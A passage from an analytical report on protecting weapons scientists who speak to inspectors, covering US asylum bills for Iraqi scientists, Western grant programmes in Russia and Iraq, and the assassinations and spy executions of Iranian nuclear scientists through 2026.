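so *R* must be below 25. The earlier example put it at 20, and relocation worked. If she has a brother in the army and elderly parents who refuse to move, she might put it at 50, and then she stays silent or stays at home. Washington was right that scientists could not speak freely in Baghdad, but moving them to a hotel in Larnaca helped only those with few close relatives left in Iraq. ElBaradei's condition was necessary for the rest, though asylum for the scientist and household would not have been enough.

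### The visa bills of 2002 and 2003

Existing American law did not allow asylum on the scale that Washington's plan needed. According to the experts' letter, the United States could offer this kind of protection to no more than 100 experts and family members a year. That would cover 20 scientists if each household had five people. The government could grant visas and asylum by other routes, but Shachtman (2002), in *U.S. Lures Iraqi Weapons Experts*, wrote that deciding who qualified could "drag on and on".

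Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter introduced the Iraqi Scientists Liberation Act in October 2002. It would have offered permanent residence to up to 500 scientists and engineers, with their immediate families, if they supplied information about Iraq's weapons. Shachtman described sceptics who thought the bill was well-meaning posturing. The Senate passed it by voice vote just before adjourning for the year, according to Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*, but the House of Representatives did not act on it.

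Biden tried again in 2003 with a bill that set out the terms in more detail, the U.S. Congress' *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003). Applicants had to meet all of these tests:

- They had worked at some time in an Iraqi programme to produce weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them.
- They had "critical and reliable information" about such a programme.
- They had given that information to the US government or were willing to.
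- They had given it to UN or IAEA inspectors, or "may be willing" to.
- Providing it had put them in danger or would do so.
- Their admission would serve the public interest or national security.

The Attorney General would decide whether a scientist met these tests, in coordination with the Secretary of State and the director of the CIA, and no court could review the decision. Under the third and fourth tests, a scientist had to be willing to tell Washington but only possibly willing to tell the UN. Had UNMOVIC offered these visas in Baghdad, it would therefore have been helping the United States collect intelligence, much as Iraqi officials already suspected.

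The bill covered the scientists' spouses, parents, sons and daughters, married or not, and any "other relative" the Attorney General chose to accept. Its limit of 500 applied only to the scientists. On paper this met Blix's objection about extended families, but officials could refuse any relative, the family had no right to appeal, and Iraq would still have had to let them all leave.

The bill would have given scientists much less security than the talk of green cards suggested. The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* reported that it would grant permanent residence, but the bill's text first gave scientists a temporary status, which the Attorney General could later make permanent at his discretion. Until then, they would have had to report their whereabouts, answer every government request for information, and waive most of their rights to fight deportation. They could still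 have objected that they would face persecution or torture if sent back. That exception would probably have protected them from imprisonment under Saddam, but it did not guarantee that they could settle permanently in the United States.

According to the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), Senator Patrick Leahy argued for the bill by saying that scientists were refusing to speak privately and might fear execution. He added that a recent law had disrupted the funding for ordinary asylum applications. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2003, too late to help any inspector. UNMOVIC's staff had left on 18 March, and the American attack had begun on 19 March.

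The House received the bill and on 24 March referred it to its Judiciary Committee (U.S. Congress). Fifteen months later, *Immigration Legislation and Issues in the 108th Congress* (Bruno, Wasem and colleagues, 2004) still listed no action beyond Senate passage. The bill appears never to have become law.

### Does a conditional visa reward invention?

Iraq accused the United States of luring scientists abroad to give false information for money. The accusation was self-serving, but visas that depend on useful information do give people a reason to lie. A scientist who knows of a hidden laboratory can qualify by reporting it, but one who knows of nothing hidden must either persuade officials that this is "critical and reliable information" or make something up.

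A hypothetical example shows how much damage a little dishonesty can do. Inspectors offer conditional visas to 200 scientists, of whom 10 know about hidden weapons and tell the truth. Of the other 190, one in ten makes up a story. The inspectors receive 29 reports of hidden weapons, of which only 10 are true. Checking lets them reject four-fifths of the false reports without losing any true ones. Roughly 70 per cent of the 14 or so remaining reports are true, which is a respectable result for intelligence work.

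But if the state has disarmed, none of the 200 knows of hidden weapons, and 20 make up a story. Four of these stories pass the same checks and therefore look credible, though all four are false. Iraq in 2003, with no stockpiles left, was much closer to this second case. Its scientists could have given Washington valuable information by explaining how Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. Officials who were sure the weapons still existed might well have judged that account unreliable and refused the visa.

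To discourage lying, the bill required scientists to disclose everything "fully and truthfully" and allowed the government to deport those who broke the conditions. Reports about weapons are also easier to check than many other secrets, provided inspectors are still in the country to visit the sites. But the threat of deportation could also encourage lying, because someone with only temporary status, whose future depends on an official's opinion of their cooperation, may be reluctant to say that they have nothing more to tell.

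One remedy is to promise protection before the interview and to base it on facts that officials can check without judging the testimony, such as the scientist's former post and the danger of going home. ElBaradei's demand for assurances in advance comes close to this. A scientist who has been promised asylum gains nothing by inventing a laboratory and can safely say that there isn't one. But some people would attend an interview mainly to emigrate, and the host country would have to resettle scientists who had told it nothing new. The experts who wanted to strip Saddam of his nuclear specialists would not have objected to this, since a specialist who had left Iraq could no longer rebuild its programme, whatever he had said.

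## Russia and Iraq: civilian jobs for former weapons scientists

Governments can keep specialists' knowledge out of a weapons programme by taking them abroad or by paying them to stay at home. The United States and its allies paid specialists to stay in Russia in the decade before the invasion of Iraq, and the United States tried the same in Iraq afterwards. These programmes are the nearest precedents for guaranteeing scientists employment, although neither paid anyone for talking to inspectors.

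### The science centre in Moscow

Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science in the New Russia*. Western governments feared that weapons scientists, who could now travel, would sell their knowledge abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and the agreement took provisional effect in March 1994 (NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*). Its founders wanted above all to keep nuclear weapons scientists from emigrating to states seeking the bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* explains.

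The centre paid for projects rather than permanent posts. An institute proposed a civilian research project, the centre reviewed it, a donor financed it, and the scientists who worked on it received grants. The grants helped to pay salaries but did not replace them. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), ISTC officials agreed that a grant did not necessarily support a scientist full-time.

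ISTC's *Fact Sheet* gives totals of more than $1.6 billion, 4,500 projects and 80,000 scientists across all the countries where it has worked. Even if all the money had gone on pay, that would be about $20,000 per scientist over the centre's lifetime. Such sums mattered because Russian wages had collapsed. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) puts the average Russian wage in 1993 at about $26 a month.

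Russian officials began saying around 2006 that the centre had finished its work, and President Dmitry Medvedev announced in 2010 that Russia would leave. Officials argued that Russia had recovered and no longer needed foreign programmes that reached into its national security establishment (Schweitzer 2012). Russian scientists could not save the centre, partly because the security services had gained influence at their expense, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. The withdrawal took effect in July 2015, and the head office moved to Astana, Kazakhstan (ISTC).

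### Did the grants keep scientists at home?

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to find out whether Western money reduced the danger. Deborah Ball was an analyst at an American weapons laboratory and Theodore Gerber a sociologist. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused them access to its own institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists Western governments worried about most.

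About a fifth of respondents said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball said that scientists who had done weapons-related research were just as willing as the others. Among the half of the sample who had received Western grants, 12 per cent would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

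The gap is large, but donors did not award grants at random. Ganguli points out that simple comparisons like this tend to exaggerate the effect of grants, because the scientists who win them differ from those who don't. For example, a chemist with good English and friends at a German university is more likely to win a Western grant, and also has better alternatives to working in North Korea.

An invented example shows that such differences could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 10 per cent of well-connected scientists would consider working for one of the four states, against 30 per cent of the others, and that grants change nobody's mind. If 90 per cent of grant recipients are well connected, 12 per cent of recipients are willing to go:

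0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

If only 25 per cent of non-recipients are well connected, 25 per cent of them are willing:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30% = 25%

These are the survey's figures, reached without assuming any effect from the grants. Reaching them requires very uneven sorting, however, so the grants probably did some good. The conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* also reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go. If able scientists simply won grants and stayed at home, Russian grants should have shown the same pattern. Foreign connections could still explain the results, since a Russian grant doesn't require them.

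Respondents may also not have answered candidly. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to evaluate the programme's own work, and a scientist hoping for another Western grant had a reason not to express interest in Iran. Even respondents who truthfully answered yes were saying only that they would consider going.

Ganguli found a cleaner test in a different programme. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to former Soviet scientists with at least three recent publications in qualifying journals. She compared scientists who had just enough publications with those who just missed the threshold, since the two groups should otherwise have been similar. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the threshold and kept people in research. They seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow, while a larger grant for research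 teams seems to have helped some leaders to leave, probably by sustaining their careers until they had an opportunity. Grants can therefore keep scientists working without reliably keeping them in the country. Ganguli's study also covers basic researchers and all emigration, so it cannot show how many weapons specialists would have gone to Iran.

### Iraqi scientists under the occupation

In Iraq, the United States began with arrests. General Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, had worked with Blix's inspectors for the Iraqi government. The Los Angeles Times' *Surrender of Top Science Advisor to Hussein Heartens U.S. Officials* recounts that in February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, accused him of belonging to a committee set up to deceive the inspectors. According to PBS (2003), al-Saadi surrendered to American soldiers on 12 April and brought a German television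 crew to film it. His wife told the Mail & Guardian that the Americans held him in solitary confinement at Baghdad's airport and allowed her to send him a one-page letter each month. Garrels (2003) reported for NPR that he was still detained in August, now labelled a prisoner of war.

Al-Saadi's detention was not a reprisal for helping inspectors, since he had represented a hostile government. But other scientists could see that he had come forward voluntarily and been detained. Mahmud Faraj Bilal al-Samarrai, the last Iraqi weapons scientist in detention, complained in a 2006 letter that he had given himself up to the CIA in March 2003 while his immediate superior never went to jail (emptywheel's *Scientist Who Destroyed Iraq’s Chemical Weapons the Last to Be Freed*). The Americans held Huda Ammash, a biologist, without charge from May 2003 to December 2005. Mohammad Munim al-Izmerly, a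 chemistry professor, died in custody. American officials said he died of natural causes, but an autopsy requested by his family found a blunt injury to the head, according to Hunter and Salama's *Iraq’s WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*.

Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's programme to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, fared much better. A few days after American troops took Baghdad, he approached the journalist Kurt Pitzer outside a hotel, carrying a newspaper story that named him as someone American officials wanted to interview (Mother Jones (2005)). He had buried centrifuge parts and drawings in his garden, and after he handed them over, the Americans moved him and his family to the United States. Two cases are too few to generalise from, and al-Saadi had held a much more senior position. But Obeidi could prove he was cooperating by handing over what he had hidden, which a scientist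 with nothing hidden could not do.

Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group from 2004, wrote that scientists risked retribution from Saddam's supporters if they talked and imprisonment by the coalition if it found them (quoted in Hunter and Salama). Most therefore hid. Duelfer thought that even after Saddam's government fell, many scientists still kept quiet because they had spent their lives under threat of "horrible punishment" for candour.

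Iraqi weapons scientists were in danger from other Iraqis. David Kay, Duelfer's predecessor, said that a gunman had shot one scientist dead within hours of a meeting with a member of Kay's team, and that another, who had been "really golden for us", survived being shot six times (Zakaria, in *Two Iraqi WMD Scientists Shot for Helping U.S*). UPI's *Iraqis killing off arms scientists* (2004) relayed a report that Iraqis had killed at least four weapons scientists before American officials could question them.

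These deaths occurred during a much wider wave of killing, which makes motives hard to establish. In September 2005 one Baghdad engineering professor counted at least 58 professors murdered since the invasion, while the higher education ministry announced 146 in two years. Some of the dead had taught Arabic or history. Kidnappers wanted ransoms, and sectarian militias also had reasons to attack academics. Nature (2006) quotes an Iraqi microbiologist in Britain who warned that it was generally impossible to attribute an assassination to any one cause or group. Kay's first case is the strongest evidence of a reprisal because the shooting came so soon after the meeting, but the killer's motive is still an inference.

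### The employment programme in Baghdad

In December 2003 the State Department announced a two-year programme to give former Iraqi weapons scientists civilian work, so that they would help rebuild Iraq and not take their expertise to hostile states (Boucher (2003), in *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts*). The first six months had a budget of $2 million, and up to $20 million was to follow for reconstruction projects, according to The Washington Times (2003).

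Alexander Dehgan, a biologist and lawyer, spent the first half of 2004 setting up the Iraq program, which he described in an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004). Iraq's military industries had employed 40,000 people, and his team wanted to reach about 500 of them. The Iraq Survey Group at first refused to share names, so he and a colleague searched decades of Iraqi scientific publications for people with relevant skills. He initially hired 50 as consultants to government ministries.

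Iraq had no working system for bank transfers from abroad, so Dehgan carried cash in from Kuwait. He also wanted to make the new centre an intergovernmental organisation like the one in Moscow, which would have put some distance between its scientists and the American occupation. The State Department's lawyers rejected this as too risky. They recommended it six months later, but by then the occupation authority, which was to be a partner, had dissolved. Dehgan called this the programme's main failure.

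Dehgan won permission to hire senior members of Saddam's Baath party, whom the occupation barred from many other jobs. Some of the most important scientists were at home without a salary, and they told him that Iranians had approached them. The programme paid more than Saddam's government, but it didn't provide the houses and cars that his government had, and insurgents offered much more money. Insurgents also threatened participants' families and, Dehgan said, considered cooperation with Americans punishable by death.

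By January 2005 the programme employed some 120 scientists, according to the State Department (UPI's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005)). Four years later the figure was only a little over 140, less than a third of Dehgan's original target, according to a leaked State Department cable, *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009). Members were meant to meet, study and work at the Baghdad centre, but its staff used the building mainly to hand out monthly stipends. The department planned to stop the stipends by March 2010 and pay for training and conferences instead.

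The programme probably kept some scientists solvent when others were trying to recruit them, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many it kept from working for Iran or the insurgents. It could not make Baghdad safe, and David Albright, a former inspector, argued in 2004 that Washington should switch to helping scientists leave. The cable's plan to "reduce" relocations abroad implies that the programme did move some members out of the country.

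### What a serving employee would need

The Moscow centre is a good model for helping specialists when an arms agreement closes their field. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61 per cent of respondents agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work.

The ISTC competed with salaries that had nearly vanished. A fund that protects a researcher who still has a job would have to match her full salary and, at an AI company, perhaps valuable shares, but it would pay only if she lost that job. Suppose a fund promises three years' pay to each of 1,000 researchers who earn $300,000 a year. If 5 per cent are dismissed, the cost is $45 million, but the fund would need access to the full $900 million for its promise to be credible, since an employer could dismiss a whole team.

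An employer who dismissed a scientist over an interview would give some other reason. If she had to prove the interview was the cause, she might wait years for a court to decide. It would be simpler to pay anyone who loses a post within, say, two years of an interview, whatever the stated reason. Some of those paid would have lost their jobs anyway. Inspectors would have to choose the interviewees themselves, because otherwise employees expecting dismissal would volunteer to get the money.

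Both programmes chose people for their expertise, not for the value of what they disclosed. A guarantee should not depend on what a scientist discloses either, for the same reason that visas should not depend on testimony. If every interviewee has the same cover, a payment also does not reveal who said what.

Neither programme had to operate under a host government that wanted to punish its participants. Russia ended the ISTC's work on its territory once it no longer wanted the centre there. A researcher whose testimony might embarrass her own government would need money held outside that government's control and a binding promise that she would not be prosecuted for accepting it. If the government might break that promise, she would also need permission to leave the country and a job abroad.

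The replacement job has to be real work as well. Dehgan found that senior scientists, used to influence and respect, would not be satisfied with payment to sit at home. Before a serving researcher is interviewed, she needs a post arranged with a named employer and a decision on whether she can keep a security clearance or work for a competitor. The new workplace must also avoid the risk at the Baghdad centre, which could expose anyone who went there to collect a stipend.

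## Iran, 2010–2026: scientists assassinated and scientists executed as spies

Iran's nuclear scientists are in danger from both Israel and their own government. Israel has killed them for their expertise, openly since June 2025 and very probably in secret before that. Iran has hanged people from its own nuclear programme as Israeli or American spies. A salary like the ones the United States paid in Baghdad would not protect them from either. An Iranian engineer whom the IAEA wants to interview has to consider who abroad might learn her name and what her own government will believe she said.

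### Six killings before the war of 2025

Israel killed six scientists before 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. The table lists six deaths before 2025 and one man who survived.

| Date | Scientist | Attack | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Ardeshir Hassanpour | Gas leak, according to Iran | Stratfor, a private US intelligence firm, blamed Israel's Mossad |
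| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Bomb on a motorcycle | Iran blamed Mossad, the CIA and Britain's MI6 |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Bomb | Iran blamed the same three |
| November 2010 | Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani (survived) | Car bomb | Iran blamed the same three |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Two gunmen on a motorcycle | Nobody claimed it |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan | Magnetic bomb on his car | Iran blamed Israel and the US; the US denied it |
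| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Gunfire at his car | Iran blamed Israel, which did not claim it |

A former senior intelligence official said people usually assumed Israel was behind the early killings, but that the Israelis "just smile" when asked (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). After the January 2012 bombing, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton denied any American involvement in violence inside Iran (Marquardt, 2012, *U.S. Denies Role in Iranian Nuclear Scientist's Assassination*).

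It was not always clear what work the victims had done. Iranian media first described Rezaeinejad as a physicist, then said they had confused his name with another man's and that he was a student, according to CBS News' *Iran denies nuclear scientist assassinated*. According to an unconfirmed Israeli report, he was working on a nuclear detonator. Ahmadi-Roshan ran procurement at the Natanz enrichment plant, according to Shane's *Adversaries of Iran Said to Be Stepping Up Covert Actions* (2012).

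Fakhrizadeh's importance was much clearer. He had led the Amad Plan, the nuclear weapons project that Iran closed or scaled down around 2003. He later headed the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND), which kept many of the same people together. Iran denies that it ever sought nuclear weapons.

### June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began a twelve-day war on 13 June 2025 by striking nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists' homes, and this time it announced the killings. An Israeli commander told Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that planners had studied about 100 scientists and chosen the most valuable targets. L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'*, a summary of an investigation by Frontline and the Washington Post, reports that the planners narrowed the list to about a dozen and compiled a dossier on each person's work, movements and home.

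Reported totals of scientists killed during the twelve days range from 11 to more than 30, largely because people were counting different things. Israel's military named 11 "senior scientists". The Institute linked all 11 to SPND and nine of them to the Amad Plan. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that at least 14 were dead, according to Dnevni avaz's *Izraelci su ubili najmanje 14 naučnika iz iranskog nuklearnog programa*.

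The Institute reached 19 by adding eight people whom Iranian media had named. It found no public evidence that any of the eight had worked for SPND or the Amad Plan. One, an AI specialist, lived opposite a building that exploded and may not have been a target. Another, the chemical engineer Tahereh Taheri, was married to one of the 11. A third, Ali Bekai Karimi, has almost the same name as Ali Bakouei Katrimi, who is on Israel's list, so the Institute may have counted one man twice.

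The Telegraph article *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025) is the source of the figure of more than 30 "researchers", which Ynetnews' *'Dead men walking'* repeats. The figure may include junior staff whose deaths attracted no coverage, or it may be too high, since the Institute searched the Iranian press extensively and found only 19 names. The best-supported count is 11 senior scientists whom Israel deliberately killed. Up to eight others with technical or academic careers also died, some perhaps as bystanders.

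Iran rejects Israel's description of the dead. Mohammad Eslami, who heads its Atomic Energy Organization, told Frontline that they were university lecturers and that their loss would have "zero impact". He has also said they had no military affiliations and has demanded that the IAEA condemn the killings (Iran International (2025)). Ten of the 11 held university posts, but according to the Institute, many did weapons work at the same time.

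The strikes killed many of the scientists' relatives and neighbours. The Washington Post and Bellingcat, an investigative group, confirmed 71 civilian deaths in five strikes on scientists. One strike hit the home of Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, an explosives specialist, while he was out, and killed his 17-year-old son. On 24 June he joined his family for a ceremony in the boy's memory, and another strike killed him and 15 relatives. A microbiologist who lived three floors below the physicist Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi told Frontline that he had lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. The microbiologist had known Tehranchi as the head of a university. The Israeli commander said planners had done everything possible to limit such deaths.

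Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Israeli military announced that it had killed SPND's chairman, Hossein Jabal Amelian, and a former chairman, Reza Mozaffari-Nia. On 28 March, airstrikes killed SPND's head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and members of his family. He had survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026).

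Nobody has published a reliable total for 2026. On 12 March Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said "we have hit a few more now", according to Republic World's *Netanyahu Says Israeli Attacks Have Killed Top Iranian Nuclear Scientist*. NV's *Через удари Ізраїлю загинув провідний іранський вчений-ядерник* (2026) noted that the Associated Press first reported this as a claim about many scientists, then corrected the number to one. Netanyahu later claimed that Israel had killed two more within days (DefenseMirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026)).

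### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

Iranian officials have claimed since at least 2011 that the IAEA exposes scientists to their killers. If that were true, even a private conversation with an inspector could be deadly, because the Agency would know the scientist's name.

The IAEA's rules forbid such disclosures. Its statute prohibits staff from revealing confidential information they learn through their work. Article 5 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows a standard text, forbids the Agency to pass what it learns under the agreement to any state, organisation or person. The Agency may, however, give specific information to its Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee it, as far as its safeguards work requires.

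The exception matters because reports to governments do not stay secret for long. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated a confidential report on Iran to its member states, and Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) carried the Associated Press's account of it the same day. Israel is a member state, so if such a report names a scientist, the Israeli government can read the name without a leak. The rules were also written mainly to protect states' industrial and nuclear secrets, and neither provision mentions a scientist's safety.

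In November 2011 Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to its head, Yukiya Amano, that releasing scientists' names had made them "targets for assassination". Ynetnews' *Iran* reports that his complaint also covered their families. Days earlier the IAEA had published a report that named one scientist, Fakhrizadeh, and alluded to researchers at three universities. The IAEA declined to comment on the accusation.

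The report cannot explain the killings that came before it. It also did not expose Fakhrizadeh, since the Security Council had already named him on a public sanctions list in 2007. Much of the Agency's evidence had come from member states' intelligence, so information about scientists had often passed from those states to the Agency, whereas Iran alleged the reverse. Soltanieh still had a reasonable point about the future, since a UN report that describes a man as the head of a weapons project gives his enemies a respectable source to quote.

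After the killing of Ahmadi-Roshan, Iran's deputy UN ambassador, Eshagh Al Habib, told the Security Council that the killers had probably used the UN sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with scientists (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*). He said that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met inspectors. An IAEA spokeswoman replied that the Agency had not released Ahmadi-Roshan's name and said, "We do not know him" (Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing*).

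The two statements could both be true, since a procurement manager might sit in on a meeting without the inspectors remembering him. The sanctions list cannot have identified Ahmadi-Roshan, because he was not on it. Even if he had met inspectors, the meeting would be weak evidence of a leak, because inspectors visited Natanz regularly. Suppose that 60 per cent of managers there (an invented figure) met inspectors in their normal work. A manager whom the killers picked at random would then have a 60 per cent chance of having met one, and a manager picked from a leaked interview list would have a 100 per cent chance. A past meeting would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely if the killers had used a leaked list as if they had picked at random. Iran offered no comparison with equally senior colleagues who had never met an inspector.

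In June 2025, days before the war, the Fars news agency reported that Iranian intelligence had obtained secret Israeli documents. These supposedly proved that the IAEA had given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of scientists who were later murdered, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The documents Iran then published fell far short of proving this. They included an email about a university panel and an Israeli request to meet Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA but then chaired a different body (JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*). Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described the material as mainly the Israeli envoy's personal correspondence. Both outlets are based in Israel or sympathetic to it, but Iran had every reason to publish its best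 evidence.

Iran's other complaints concern documents and places more than people. In 2016 it asked the IAEA to review the Agency's own security after the press described an Iranian planning document, which the Agency denied leaking (Davenport, 2016, *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*). In March 2026 Iran accused Grossi of breaching the safeguards agreement by discussing where its nuclear material and facilities were (Mehr News Agency, *Iran slams Grossi’s remarks as violation of safeguards deal*). He had told reporters that a new enrichment facility at Isfahan was underground and that inspectors had not visited it (Iran International, *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*).

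### Other ways to find a scientist

Israel did not need the IAEA to learn most of these names. The Security Council listed Abbasi-Davani in 2007 as a senior defence ministry scientist. According to the Institute's biographies, at least seven of the 11 people on Israel's list were under American sanctions. The United States sanctioned Seddighi Saber in May 2025, a month before his death, and Fouladvand in October 2025, about six months before his. Officials who impose sanctions and officers who select targets both start from intelligence about who runs the programme, so the overlap does not show that the sanctions lists caused the deaths.

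In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of the Amad Plan from Tehran. It included records of meetings in August and September 2003 at which leaders discussed which work to hide. The records attribute remarks to individual scientists, including Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani. Scientists' names also appeared in academic journals. Three of the scientists killed in 2025 had written papers with Shahriari, who was killed in 2010, so anyone who looked up his co-authors would have found them.

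None of these sources would have shown Israel which apartment to hit on a particular night. An IAEA interview might confirm that a scientist was important, but it would rarely reveal where he slept. Israel had Mossad for that, and L'Orient Today says Mossad had more than 100 Iranian agents for the operation.

The choice of victims also counts against Iran's theory, because keeping two of them away from inspectors did not protect them. Seyed Asghar Hashemitabar, a detonation specialist, was on Israel's list. According to the Institute, the Associated Press reported in 2011 that Iran had identified him to the IAEA as working in the nuclear programme but would not let inspectors question him. Fakhrizadeh never gave the IAEA an interview either.

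There is no public evidence that anyone killed an Iranian scientist for cooperating with inspectors. Al Habib alleged only that interviews had helped the killers identify Ahmadi-Roshan. An individual inspector could still have leaked information, and outsiders cannot audit the Agency's private dealings with intelligence services. A leak would have added little to what Israel already knew about the most senior scientists, but it would have been more dangerous for a middle-ranking specialist whom no sanctions list or stolen document had named.

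### Scientists the inspectors could not meet

The IAEA asked to interview Fakhrizadeh about the Physics Research Centre, a military-linked institute he had once headed, but Iran refused. The Security Council's 2007 sanctions entry for him mentions both the request and the refusal, so the inspectors' interest in him became public even though the request led to no interview.

Protecting him from assassins was probably not Iran's original reason for refusing access to him, though it became a much better one later. Iran had refused by March 2007, when the only death in the earlier table was Hassanpour's, which Iran called an accident. In January 2012, two days after Ahmadi-Roshan's death, the press reported that Iran would admit a senior IAEA team. It was still unclear whether the team could interview suspected leaders of a weapons programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Covert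 bombing kills another Iranian nuclear scientist*.

Since the 2025 war, a refusal has been even harder to interpret. A senior Iranian official told the Telegraph that most surviving scientists had left their homes and university posts and were living with their families in safe houses in Tehran or villas in northern coastal cities. People with no connection to the nuclear programme had taken over their teaching. Iran also asked the scientists whether they still trusted their bodyguards and replaced the guards of those who said no. Israel reportedly had a list of about 100 scientists who had to change careers or become targets. A former Israeli intelligence officer told the Telegraph that any scientist who dealt with "the nuclear issue" would be killed or threatened with death.

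If the IAEA asked for these people's names and whereabouts today, Iran would have a sound reason to refuse even if it had no secret programme. As in Iraq, a refusal would be weak evidence of hidden weapons work.

The inspectors' interview schedule could also endanger people. Suppose a foreign intelligence service suspects 100 scientists and knows that 10 of them are essential to a weapons programme, but not which 10. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being essential. The inspectors ask to interview 20 of the 100, including eight of the essential 10. If the schedule leaks, the chance rises to 40 per cent for each person on it and falls to 2.5 per cent for everyone else.

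The inspectors could disguise their interest by adding 60 names at random from the other 80. About 9.5 of the 80 people on the schedule, or 12 per cent, would then be essential, so the foreign service would learn almost nothing from it. But the inspectors would have to conduct 80 interviews instead of 20, and 60 more scientists would have to explain to Iranian security officers what they had talked about.

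### Three men hanged as spies

Shahram Amiri, a researcher at a university linked to Iran's defence ministry, disappeared in June 2009 during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. A year later he appeared in videos from the United States, saying in one that American and Saudi agents had kidnapped him and in another that he was free and studying. In July 2010 he went to the office in Washington that handled Iran's interests and then flew home, where officials gave him a hero's welcome.

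American officials said he had come willingly, provided information and been eligible for about $5 million. Some thought he had returned because he feared for his wife and young son, who were still in Iran. Iran later arrested him. His family believed he was serving a ten-year sentence, but the authorities hanged him in August 2016. A judiciary spokesman said he had given vital information to the enemy.

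Like Hussein Kamel, Amiri left safely and then returned home. Kamel had taken his household abroad, but Amiri's wife and child were still within the government's reach. If the American explanation is right, a new country and a large payment were not enough to keep Amiri abroad. The charge against him concerned the United States, so the case does not show what Iran would do to a scientist who spoke only to the IAEA.

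Iran hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist, on 6 August 2025. The judiciary accused him of passing information to Israel about a scientist who died in the June war. According to Ynetnews, the authorities also held him responsible for helping the killers of his colleagues. The judiciary said he had met Mossad officers five times in Vienna. The IAEA has its headquarters there, so the allegation could make even an ordinary official trip to the Agency look suspicious in retrospect. Rights groups have long objected that Iranian courts rely on coerced confessions in spying cases, and the judiciary published no evidence that outsiders could test.

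Iran arrested Mehdi Farid in May 2023, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. After the prosecutor appealed, a new trial in July 2025, the month after the war with Israel, ended in a death sentence for the same alleged conduct. Iran hanged him on 22 April 2026 for "extensive cooperation" with Mossad. Khaleej Times' *Iran executes former nuclear employee on spying charges* (2026) cites rights groups outside Iran for this account of the trials.

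Accounts differ even on who employed him. The judiciary's website called him a manager in the Passive Defence Organisation, a civil defence body, but the organisation denied that he had ever held a position there. Two rights groups, Iran Human Rights and HRANA, said he had worked for the Atomic Energy Organization. If so, he belonged to the organisation whose staff IAEA inspectors deal with most.

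Farid's case suggests that a scientist can't know *L*, the loss from a reprisal, when he speaks. If the authorities accuse him of saying something in a quiet year and try him again after a war, the sentence may reflect the war. A guarantee that covers only the penalties in force on the day of the interview would not be enough.

The three executions took place during a much wider use of the death penalty. Rights groups counted at least 1,639 executions in Iran in 2025 for offences of all kinds, according to CBS News' *Iran hangs man over alleged spying for Israeli intel agency*. Hangings for alleged spying continued through the 2026 war, and RFE/RL's *Iran Hangs Two It Claims 'Spied' For Israel As Execution Surge Continues* reported two more in August. Most of the people hanged as spies were not nuclear scientists, and none of the charges described here involved talking to an IAEA inspector.

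### Could Iran prosecute an authorised interview?

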